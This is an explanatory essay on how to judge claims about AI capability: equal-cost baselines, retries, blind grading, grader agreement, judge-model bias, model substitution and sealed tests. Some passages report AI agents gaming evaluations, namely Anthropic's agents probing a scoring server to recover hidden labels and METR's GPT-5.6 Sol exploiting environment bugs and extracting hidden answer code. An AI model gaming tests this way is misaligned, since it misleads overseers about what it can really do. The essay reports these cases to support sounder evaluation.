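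Clock time is the natural measure when there's a deadline or when the comparison is with people. But it's a weak limit on a computer system, since a company can run a thousand copies during the same hour.

In the six-question report, both conditions use Model A, so the author should match tokens and note any tools. If the method uses 200,000 tokens per question and a plain answer uses 20,000, the baseline should get ten plain attempts, with the same rule for choosing among them. If the author's work was part of the method, the baseline should get the same amount of work from the author.

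Even a comparison with well-matched budgets shows success at only one level of spending. The costs of Astra's successes show how much the choice of level can matter. The table gives the share of attempts that had succeeded by each level of spending.

| Spending per attempt | Problem 74 | Problem 126 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

With a $100 limit, Astra would have looked unable to solve problem 126, but with a $300 limit it would have looked completely reliable on both problems. These figures are approximate because the agent's set-up varied and a model might work faster if it were told it had less to spend.

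A curve can also show what kind of gain a method produces. Suppose the method solves 50% of questions with 20,000 tokens and plain Model A solves 30%, but both solve 60% with 200,000. The method then saves money, which is useful, but it doesn't let Model A solve more questions than it could by trying for longer.

Giving a model more tokens per attempt isn't interchangeable with giving it more attempts, either. Astra's only proof of problem 571 cost $617, so a tester who split that money evenly between two attempts would have cut off the successful run about halfway.

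### Elaborate methods at equal cost

This comparison matters most for methods that use several models at once, because they use so many tokens. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a social media post by Andrew Curran about a team in which Claude Opus coordinated four copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet. By his account, the team performed 90% better and used about 15 times as many tokens.

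If the plain model solved 20% of the tasks, a 90% improvement would bring it to 38%. Three independent attempts would include at least one right answer 49% of the time, and fifteen would do so 96% of the time. This comparison favours repeated attempts because it assumes someone can recognise the right answer, and open-ended tasks often have no reliable way to do that. The fair baseline would be 15 plain attempts, with a vote or a judge model to choose among them. Curran's figures don't include that baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the gain came from the teamwork or only from the extra tokens.

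Adamczewski and Bloom tested added complexity more directly. Their agent can delegate work to copies of itself, keep a lasting memory and a to-do list, and consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline. On OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, neither the more elaborate agent nor access to the papers changed accuracy compared with a basic agent with minimal tools. They kept both because future models may make better use of them.

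That result covers one kind of task, and it doesn't compare either agent with repeated attempts at equal cost. Some methods keep their advantage when budgets match. The better scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, for example, raised Astra's scores while costing less. But an author who credits a method that uses 15 times as many tokens as a plain attempt should show that it beats 15 plain attempts.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

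In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Each system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

Tao, who won a gold medal at the contest as a student, responded on the social network Mastodon. He argued that it's a mistake to treat a task as simply within or beyond the ability of current AI, because the answer can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources, the help and the way people report the results. He asked readers to imagine changing the rules for a team of six students, who normally work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours for three problems. The team leader might:

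- give the students several days for each problem
- rewrite the problems in a more convenient form
- allow calculators, textbooks, proof-checking software or the internet
- let all six work together on the same problem
- suggest promising approaches and stop students who are wasting time
- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best
- withdraw the team without telling anyone if no solution is good enough.

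The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered rules. Tao said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results if the companies hadn't disclosed their methods before the contest. He later added that his remarks weren't about any single result.

The best-of-k formula applies to two of his changes. If each of six students has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the team leader has a 74% chance of getting at least one correct solution. The formula also applies when companies withdraw silently. If five companies each have a 20% chance of reaching gold and only the successful ones announce it, there's a 67% chance that the public will hear of at least one gold and no failures.

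AI companies had already made some of the other changes. Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Google's 2024 system, which scored 28 points, needed people to prepare the questions by hand and ran over the time limit. In 2025, some companies submitted proofs in Lean. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that their systems needed specially written questions and still took days.

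The organisers could judge the proofs but not how the companies had produced them. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of its solutions. But The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) quotes his statement that the IMO couldn't validate the methods, including how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the results. OpenAI hadn't taken part in the official process for AI companies and had used its own graders.

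In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader at the contest argued that someone outside the companies should set and publish the test conditions. The grader also objected to companies calling their results "officially graded" when they had only consulted a few individual graders.

OpenAI's staff answered several points on Tao's list. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and the official problem statements. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists had to agree on every score. His colleague Jerry Tworek said they had done very little work specific to the contest and had used no evaluation harness. Wei gave the main exam conditions in his announcement, although Marcus wrote that OpenAI hadn't stated whether its model took the exam under the same conditions as the students.

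Wei's announcement doesn't include how many copies of the model ran at once, how many solutions they produced or how the system chose which to submit. Google disclosed that its system explored several solutions in parallel and had received a collection of solved problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. It didn't disclose how much computing the system used. Riehl compares this kind of selection to several students working separately, then meeting to choose the best solution to submit.

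*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models with one another. Almost all high-school students would still score zero even with most of the extra help on his list. If an AI system can run many copies of itself in a real job, it's fair to let it do so in a test.

I think this is right about the claim that these systems could solve five Olympiad problems, if OpenAI described its conditions accurately. Nobody had to pick the good answers if the system did so itself, and Wei said the model "knew" that it had no correct solution to the sixth problem. But Tao is right about comparisons with students. A gold medal measures what one person can do alone in nine hours, and a system that runs many copies for nine hours gets much more working time in total. The same problem affects any claim that one company's model had overtaken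 the other's.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic compared AI agents directly with people in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the problem, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one which of two chat replies is better. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

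A result of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and starting direction, and all could use a shared forum and a server that scored their results.

Nine agents working for five days did 45 days of work, compared with 14 for two people working for seven days. The agents could also work through the night. A threefold difference in working days probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97. A better comparison would also count how many ideas each side tested on the server, since each score helps the researcher or agent decide what to try next.

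Some agents exploited that feedback. One worked out the test's correct labels by submitting different answers and comparing the server's responses. Another found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Neither trick would help with the real problem, where no server has the correct answers.

The agents had worked on small Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. On new tasks with these models, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in code. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was half a point and not statistically significant. So the method worked beyond a single dataset, but its success depended heavily on the model and task. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. It also says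 that it tried only one simple way of evaluating the production model, and that others might give better results.

The experiment is also evidence against treating extra copies as independent attempts. Without different starting directions, all the agents quickly converged on the same ideas. When nine copies pursue one idea, the best-of-k formula greatly overstates how much the extra copies help.

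### Showing the first result

An author can prevent undisclosed retries simply by promising to publish the first answer. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, where he invited readers to send questions for Claude Opus 4.6. He promised to show "the first result I get", instead of asking in many different ways and showing only the good answers. He might follow up on a mediocre answer, but in the same chat, so that readers could see every follow-up question. He also disclosed an instruction he had added to his settings telling the model to think hard and search the web if it might otherwise make something up.

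This rule fixes k at 1 and makes any human help visible. It works best when the author makes the promise before the questions arrive, as Alexander did. Otherwise someone can practise on a question until the prompt works, then open a new chat and truthfully call the next answer the first one in that chat. The rule doesn't supply a baseline, and Alexander didn't promise to answer every question, so he still had some choice over which ones to include.

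If the six-question report had followed this rule and still had five of six answers right, retries could not explain the result. If only one or two of the first answers were right, the report could still include the later successes, with the number of attempts beside each.

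## Grading answers without knowing where they came from

A promise to publish first answers stops an author from hiding retries, but someone still has to grade the answers. In the six-question report, the author graded them, knowing that every answer came from the method and probably hoping it had worked.

### How a lenient grader creates a gain

Suppose Model A answers the same 50 hard questions with and without the method, and actually gets 10 right (20%) each time. Its answers are long with the method and short without it. The grader accepts every right answer, but also accepts 30% of the wrong long answers and 5% of the wrong short ones.

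| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Reported score | 22 of 50 (44%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The method seems to add 20 percentage points, although it only made the answers longer. A bigger test wouldn't reveal the mistake. With 5,000 questions, the scores would still be about 44% and 24%, and the narrower error bars would make the false gain look more certain. On six questions, this grader would mark at least five of the method's answers correct 6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a grader who made no mistakes.

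Such a difference could arise because a long answer often mentions several possibilities, and a grader who knows the right one may spot it and give credit even if the model settled on something else. This can't happen with a short answer that mentions only a wrong possibility. An author who hopes the method works may also reread its disappointing answers in search of a better interpretation, and not do the same for the plain model's.

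Partial credit gives the author even more opportunity to favor the method. Suppose the method produces three right answers and two half-right ones, while the plain model produces one right answer and two half-right ones. The method wins five to three if half-right answers count and three to one if they don't. But an author who decides case by case after reading the answers could count the method's half-right answers but not the plain model's, and report five to one.

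Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored 298 on the US bar exam. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* replicated the multiple-choice part of that score, but found several problems with the grading of the written parts that put the essay score in doubt.

### A perfect score at MIT

Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (June 2023) that GPT-4 had solved all 288 questions in a test set drawn from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. GPT-4 also graded the answers by comparing them with the official solutions. Its score was 90% without special prompting and rose to 93% with worked examples in the prompt, 95% with step-by-step reasoning, 97% with self-criticism and 100% with expert personas.

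As the claim spread on Twitter, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the data and code and published a rebuttal. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), a Chinese news report, reproduces the program's main loop. For each of three expert personas, the program tried up to three prompts and stopped when GPT-4 graded an answer as correct. If all three failed, it asked for up to two revisions. One of the revision prompts included a statement that the model's previous answer was incorrect. GPT-4 could therefore grade up to 15 answers to a single question.

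This design has two consequences. The score could only rise, because each new technique got only the questions that the earlier ones had failed.

Retries also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer, and the probability follows the same formula as best of k. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, there is a 54% chance that it will accept at least one of 15 independent wrong answers to the same question. The chance is lower if the wrong answers are similar and the grader treats them alike. On multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of the test set, the model could keep trying options until it reached the right one, even if the grader made no mistakes.

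The students found at least ten questions that nobody could have solved from the information given, so the perfect score was a sign that something was wrong. One of these questions was a variation on an earlier problem that was missing from the dataset. Some prompts also contained worked examples that were nearly identical to the question being asked, with the solution to that question included. The code for the plain prompt swapped the question with the name of an expert, so the model was told that it was the question and asked to answer the name.

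When Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the plain prompt and had people grade 96 of the answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect. The rest were invalid or mostly correct, and counting all of them as correct would still give only 68%, far below the published 90%. These grades were preliminary. The students had also already criticised the paper, which could have led them to grade strictly, but they published their grading spreadsheet and invited corrections.

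Iddo Drori, who had posted the paper, withdrew it after nine days because the team lacked permission to release the data. In a statement quoted by Wccftech (2023), three MIT professors said that he had posted it without the consent of many co-authors. Their statement ends, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The rebuttal didn't establish that GPT-4 couldn't get one. According to 新智元, Chowdhuri said he was criticizing the paper's methods, and that language models might still be able to pass MIT's courses.

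### Deciding how to count cheating

Graders also need a rule for answers a model reached by cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, showed how much this rule can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

On METR's usual scaffold, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

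| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate Sol, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well Sol can get a passing grade, which is a different ability from doing the task. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a model this capable.

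METR had a standard rule for counting attempts in which the model cheated, and it also published the results under the alternatives, so readers can see how much the rule changes the result. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. The choice of rule would also affect the six-question report if Model A had cheated on one of its five successes. The author could truthfully report four of six (67%) by counting that answer as a failure, four of five (80%) by dropping it, or five of six (83%) by counting it as a success, and would be tempted to report the last if no rule had been set beforehand.

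### Blind grading, step by step

A tester can prevent most of these problems by fixing the rules first and hiding which condition produced each answer.

1. Write the answer key and the rubric before running the model. The rubric states what earns full, partial and no credit. It should also cover cheating, refusals and answers that offer several possibilities.
2. Pool the answers from all conditions. Six questions, two conditions and four runs of each make 48 answers.
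3. Give each answer a random code, and remove labels and telltale formatting, such as section headings that only the method's prompt asks for. Somebody who won't be grading keeps the list of codes.
4. Randomise the order. It helps to grade all the answers to one question together, so that they face the same standard.
5. Add known wrong answers, both long and short. A grader who accepts 30% of wrong long answers will accept at least one of ten planted ones 97% of the time. A few known right answers will expose a grader who rejects too much.
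6. Have two people grade every answer separately.
7. Settle their disagreements, with a third person if necessary, and record every change. Only then look up the codes and calculate the scores.

The planted wrong answers are a negative control for the grader, as the repaired FreeBSD function was for the models that kept reporting flaws in it.

Writing the rubric is the hardest step when a question has many acceptable answers. The UK AI Security Institute asks models hundreds of such questions. In a blog post, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, its staff members Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend specific guidance on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. The question also has to match the guidance, so if the guidance requires at least two items from a list of five, the question must ask for two.

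The institute usually has people or AI systems answer the draft questions, then revises the questions and guidance, and repeats this two or three times. If the trial answers are hard to grade, the guidance needs more work. In a small experiment, the trial answers should not come from the final test, because an author who revises the rubric after reading the method's final answers can unintentionally fit it to them.

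### When the style gives away the condition

Removing labels won't hide much from graders if the method produces 2,000 words and the plain model produces two sentences. The simplest solution is to have both conditions end with a short final answer in a fixed format, and grade only that. This works when the answer is a number, a name, or a program that the tester can run.

Showing graders only the final answer doesn't work for a proof or a plan, because they also have to judge the reasoning. Somebody can instead rewrite all the answers in the same plain style to hide where they came from. The rewriter, whether a person or a model, may correct a mistake without noticing, so they shouldn't see the answer key, and somebody else should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals. A sham control also makes the source harder to guess, because its answers should be about as long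 and elaborate as the method's.

After grading, the tester can check whether the blinding worked by asking the graders to guess which condition produced each answer. With 24 answers from each condition, a grader who guesses at random will get about 24 of 48 right, and 32 or more less than 2% of the time. A grader who does that well probably wasn't blind, and the write-up should disclose the result. But the grader may also have guessed correctly because the method's answers really were better, so the tester can ask what the guesses were based on.

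### How closely two graders agree

Suppose two graders mark the 48 answers and produce these results.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 18 | 6 |
| First grader rejects | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 38 of 48 answers, or 79%, but two people who graded by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

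kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first grader accepted 24 answers (50%) and the second accepted 22 (46%). If they had accepted answers independently at those rates, both would have accepted 23% of the answers and both would have rejected 27%, so they would have agreed on 50%. They actually agreed on 79%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.58. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

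A kappa of 0.58 means the two graders broadly agree on what counts as a right answer, but not closely enough to rely on either grader alone or to support a claim about a small difference between conditions. They disagree on ten answers, so the number that pass could be anywhere from 18 to 28. If all ten came from the method's 24 answers, the way the graders settled them could move the method's score by 42 percentage points. A gain of 20 points, about five answers, could easily depend on those decisions. If the gain were more than ten answers, there would still be a gain however the disagreements were settled.

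The kappa is itself uncertain. With only 48 answers, its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.81.

Verbal labels for kappa don't help much. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of legal judgments, calls a kappa of 0.452 between a judge model and human experts "substantial", although it is only moderate on a common scale. The AI Security Institute uses Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can also handle partial credit. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically find values of 0.75 to 0.90 once a set of questions is final. The 48 answers above would have an alpha of about 0.59, which suggests their rubric needs another revision.

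High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right. Two graders who both favor long answers will accept the same wrong ones and still get a high kappa. Wrong answers planted in the set can reveal this bias.

### Judge models and their mistakes

Human grading is slow, so many testers use a judge model. Like the lenient grader, a judge model can accept wrong answers, but it can also reject right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the true score is 20%, the measured score will be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. If the true score is 90%, the measured score will be 84%. This judge's error is therefore largest on questions that the model usually gets wrong, where it inflates the score.

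A tester who knows both error rates can correct the score:

true score = (reported score − false acceptances) / (1 − false acceptances − false rejections)

For the judge above, this gives (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), which returns the true 20%.

The correction can enlarge a false gain if the tester applies one error rate to two conditions whose rates differ. In the example at the start of this section, the grader falsely accepted 30% of wrong long answers and 5% of wrong short ones. With those separate rates, the formula correctly turns the method's 44% and the plain model's 24% into 20%. A tester who used the average rate of 17.5% for both would get 32% for the method and 8% for the plain model, increasing the false gain from 20 points to 24. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify any error rates that they share between models. It also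 warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner.

Judge models are still swayed by things that shouldn't affect their verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias, including the position, length and emotional tone of an answer. Averaged over the twelve, the median 2026 judge model changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 and GPT-4o changed 8.7, so the newer judges were not clearly less biased than GPT-4o.

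The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such bias in any of 21 judges, and suggests that the bias has shrunk substantially over the past two generations of models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found large differences between judges when answers were padded with filler. Several, including Meta's Llama, preferred the longer version, while Claude leaned toward the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer really was more complete, every judge chose it at least 88% of the time.

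These results may differ because the two studies made answers longer in different ways. *Reliability without Validity* used only one rubric and one measure of length, and cautions against applying its result to other settings. *Judging the Judges* concludes that testers should check the judge they actually use, which I think is the safest conclusion.

A judge with little bias toward length can still be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* reports a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o as a judge, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. This is a clear improvement, but even GPT-5.4 is only about as consistent as the two human graders in the example above. According to RAND, judge models can disagree with experts particularly in specialised scientific fields, where many of the hardest questions come from.

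### Checking a judge model against people

The basic way to check a judge is to have human experts grade a sample of answers without knowing where they came from, then compare their grades with the judge's. A judge that grades a weak model's answers well may still do badly on a stronger model's. The AI Security Institute typically collects about 50 expert grades for each set of questions when it tests a new system that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar model family.

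A tester comparing a method with a baseline should collect a sample from each condition. In the example with 50 questions, human graders would find that each condition had 40 wrong answers and that the judge had accepted 12 of the long ones but two of the short ones. That is enough to show the bias but not to measure it precisely, because with 12 of 40 the true rate of false acceptance could be from about 17% to 47%.

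The judge's rate of agreement with the human graders can be misleading here. Because 80% of the answers are wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the graders 80% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this measure.

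If the check goes badly, the tester can improve the judge's instructions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen got their biggest improvements this way, especially by having the judge reason step by step and giving it examples of graded answers. Grading each answer several times and taking the most common grade helped less, with little further benefit after ten repeats. In their sample prompt, they tell the judge to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and accept different wording with the same meaning. They also tell it that a scientist wrote the answer, which hides that it came from an AI system. They test the improved judge on answers they didn't use to improve it, for the same reason a prompt-writer needs held-out questions.

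Many people suspect that models favour their own answers. The institute found no evidence of this when it compared its automated grades with those of human experts. However, its judges had detailed guidance for each question, and a judge asked only which answer is better has more room to favour its own.

### Expert graders who know the source

Sometimes the people best qualified to grade an answer can't do it blind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could answer a research question well enough for a leading conference. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results, because the questions were new and they had already spent months on them.

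The reviewers scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Either fact could have made them harsher than an ordinary reviewer, the opposite of a hopeful author's bias. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but argue that the papers were so poor that it didn't affect the outcome.

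The published evidence supports the reviewers' judgments. One reviewer pointed out that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which is a logical error rather than a matter of taste. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. The agents' own AI reviewers, which saw only the finished papers and a review form, raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance.

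The agreement of those AI reviewers is limited evidence that they can recognise quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Including a known good paper would have helped distinguish the two kinds of reviewer. A more lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

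Ordinary blind review would have had problems too. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper. And a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

For small experiments, combining the two approaches would be better. Experts in the field who haven't worked on the exact question could grade the agent's paper alongside several human papers on the same topic, without knowing which one the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews of both papers and invite other experts to judge the agents' work, but they have withheld one of the agents' papers because the human paper on the same question isn't public yet.

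## When the model is unnamed or the method unpublished

Blind graders could mark the answers in the six-question report without knowing what Model A is or how the method works. To check anything beyond the marks, a reader needs to know at least one of these, and the author has withheld both.

### What each omission costs

If readers knew the model's name, they could look up its published scores, including the 20% the author quotes, and find out whether its training data could have included the six questions. They could also run the plain model on those questions to get the missing baseline.

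A model's name doesn't fully identify it, because a company can change the model and keep the name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 and later found that the final version performed worse. Someone who reran the test on the final version could have wrongly concluded that the preview's result was false. A good write-up gives the full version label, the settings and the date of each run.

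An unpublished method is a more serious problem than an unnamed model. The method might include hints from the author, twenty retries per question or a web search that turned up the answers, and any of these could produce five successes in six. Other researchers can't remove parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter, or try it on another model. Readers also have to trust that the author has a repeatable method and didn't just spend an hour helping the model with each question.

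Disclosing either the model or the method still helps, because readers can run the baseline on a named model or try a published method on models they choose.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some methods are dangerous to publish. A prompt that makes a model much better at finding software flaws could help criminals too. But its author can show it to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or test it on harmless questions and publish only the scores.

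Other authors hope to sell what they have found. They can keep the prompt on their own server and let an outsider send questions to the server, or they can show the prompt to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A company may be testing a model it hasn't released, as OpenAI was with its unnamed Olympiad model. It can give outside testers temporary access before the release, as several companies already do.

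None of these reasons prevents a trusted outsider from testing the method, so it's fair to ask an author who cites one of them whether any outsider has tested it.

### Asking a model what it is

The name a model gives when asked is poor evidence of which model it is. The name comes from the model's training data or from the service's hidden instructions. A service can instruct any model to give a different name, and a model trained on another model's writing may give the other model's name even if nobody planned it.

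In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B that he said had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. He called it the best open model in the world and published scores close to those of the leading closed models. He also released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could test it within days, and they got much lower scores.

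Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload, and he gave some testers access to a private version through an online service. That version did better. Users then reported that some replies identified the model as Claude, and that the service seemed to delete the word "Claude" from its output. Training on text written by Claude could have caused the identification, but the apparent filter was harder to explain. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied that the service had used Claude. He later said a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some of the original scores.

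Because Shumer had released the weights, outsiders could quickly see that the published model didn't match the claims. They couldn't inspect the private service the same way, so they had to argue from clues in its replies.

### Comparing many replies

Comparing many answers from two services is better evidence of which model they run than asking once about identity. Suppose a tester asks each service to name a city 500 times. If one answers "Paris" 40% of the time and the other 22%, the gap is about six standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the two match on this request and many others, they probably run the same model or close relatives. A mismatch doesn't prove that the models differ, because a hidden instruction or a higher temperature also changes the mix of answers.

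Researchers have developed more formal tests to catch providers who advertise one model and serve another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant and a model from a different family. The tester assumes at first that the replies come from the advertised model, then looks for evidence against that. A good test should rarely flag an honest provider or miss a dishonest one.

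*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that compares a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. The tester gives both the same prompt, scores the replies by how typical they are of the model, and ranks the service's reply among the copy's. If the service is running the advertised model, every rank is equally likely, so about a tenth of its replies should fall in the lowest tenth of the ranking. Ranks that cluster at one end suggest a different model. In experiments with Google's small model Gemma 2 9B, this test detected a compressed copy better than earlier tests did.

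A provider can make substitution harder to detect by switching models on only some requests. If it switches on 10% of them, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six questions will go to the wrong model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case that measures how improbable each reply is under the advertised model. A change of temperature or hidden instructions shifts the whole batch, whereas replies from a substitute stand out individually and remain unusual across temperatures. The test takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Its evaluation covered 143,955 responses and included 26 honest services to check for false positives.

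Both tests require a copy of the advertised model that the tester can run, so they don't work for closed models such as Claude. With a closed model, the tester can only compare the model's replies with those of another service. The tests also don't work on Model A unless the author lets somebody query it. Even then, a match today wouldn't prove that the same model produced the six answers in the report.

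### Hash commitments

A hash commitment lets an author keep a method secret for now and prove later that they didn't change it after seeing the results. A hash function turns any file into a short code. The common function SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to make two files with the same code.

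1. The author writes a file that contains the full prompt, the model's version, the settings and the rule for choosing a final answer.
2. They add a long random string. Without it, a reader could test guesses. If the file contained only a model's name, for example, the reader could hash the names of all the likely models and look for a match.
3. They hash the file and publish the code somewhere that records a date they can't alter.
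4. They run the test.
5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, they publish the file, including the random string. Anyone can then hash it and compare the codes.

If the codes match, the file existed in exactly that form when the author published the code. The match doesn't prove that the method works, that the author used it in the test, or that there was only one file. An author could publish codes for 20 prompts in different places and later reveal only the prompt that did best. To prevent this, the organiser should collect the codes before the test and accept only one from each claimant.

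The person who writes the questions can use the same technique to commit to the answer key. The claimant then knows that nobody changed the key after reading the answers.

### A sealed test

A sealed test lets outsiders measure a method's results while its author keeps the details private.

1. The claimant commits to the method and tells the organiser in confidence which model it uses.
2. An outsider writes held-out questions and commits to the answer key.
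3. Both sides agree on the attempts, tokens, tools and time for each question, and on what to do if a program crashes.
4. The claimant runs the method on their own machine while somebody watches, or hands it over as a program that runs on the organiser's machine.
5. The organiser runs the same model without the method on the same questions and with the same budget.
6. Outsiders grade all the answers blind.
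7. The organiser publishes every result, including the failures.

The organiser's machine is the safer choice in step 4. On the claimant's computer, a hidden helper could supply an answer or a second program could make extra attempts, and an observer on a video call might miss both. On their own machine, the organiser can let the program contact only the model's service, and can check the token count against the service's bill. The organiser will also be able to read the secret prompt, so the claimant may want a confidentiality agreement. The company that runs the model also receives the questions, so nobody should treat them as held-out again.

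ARC Prize's verification already works much like this. It ran Land's system and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on puzzles that their developers hadn't seen. Each puzzle has an exact answer, so grading takes no judgement. ARC Prize also publishes scores for plain models, but these aren't equal-cost baselines. It tests only its own kinds of puzzle, so it can't check a method meant to improve answers in chemistry.

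*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators of closed or unreleased models.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | Minimal |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial |
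| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate matter, because evaluators often get days when they need weeks. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting a company's secrets with safeguards that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. They accept that these safeguards take staff time, and that some technical tools for private access are still too slow or awkward to use at scale.

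Their access levels are meant for finding dangerous capabilities, where further training can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Testing whether a prompt works requires much less access. AL1 would be enough if the company also disclosed the settings and kept the same version available until the outside testers had finished.

### First Proof

Abouzaid, Blumberg and other mathematicians came close to running a sealed test with *First Proof* (2026), which published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

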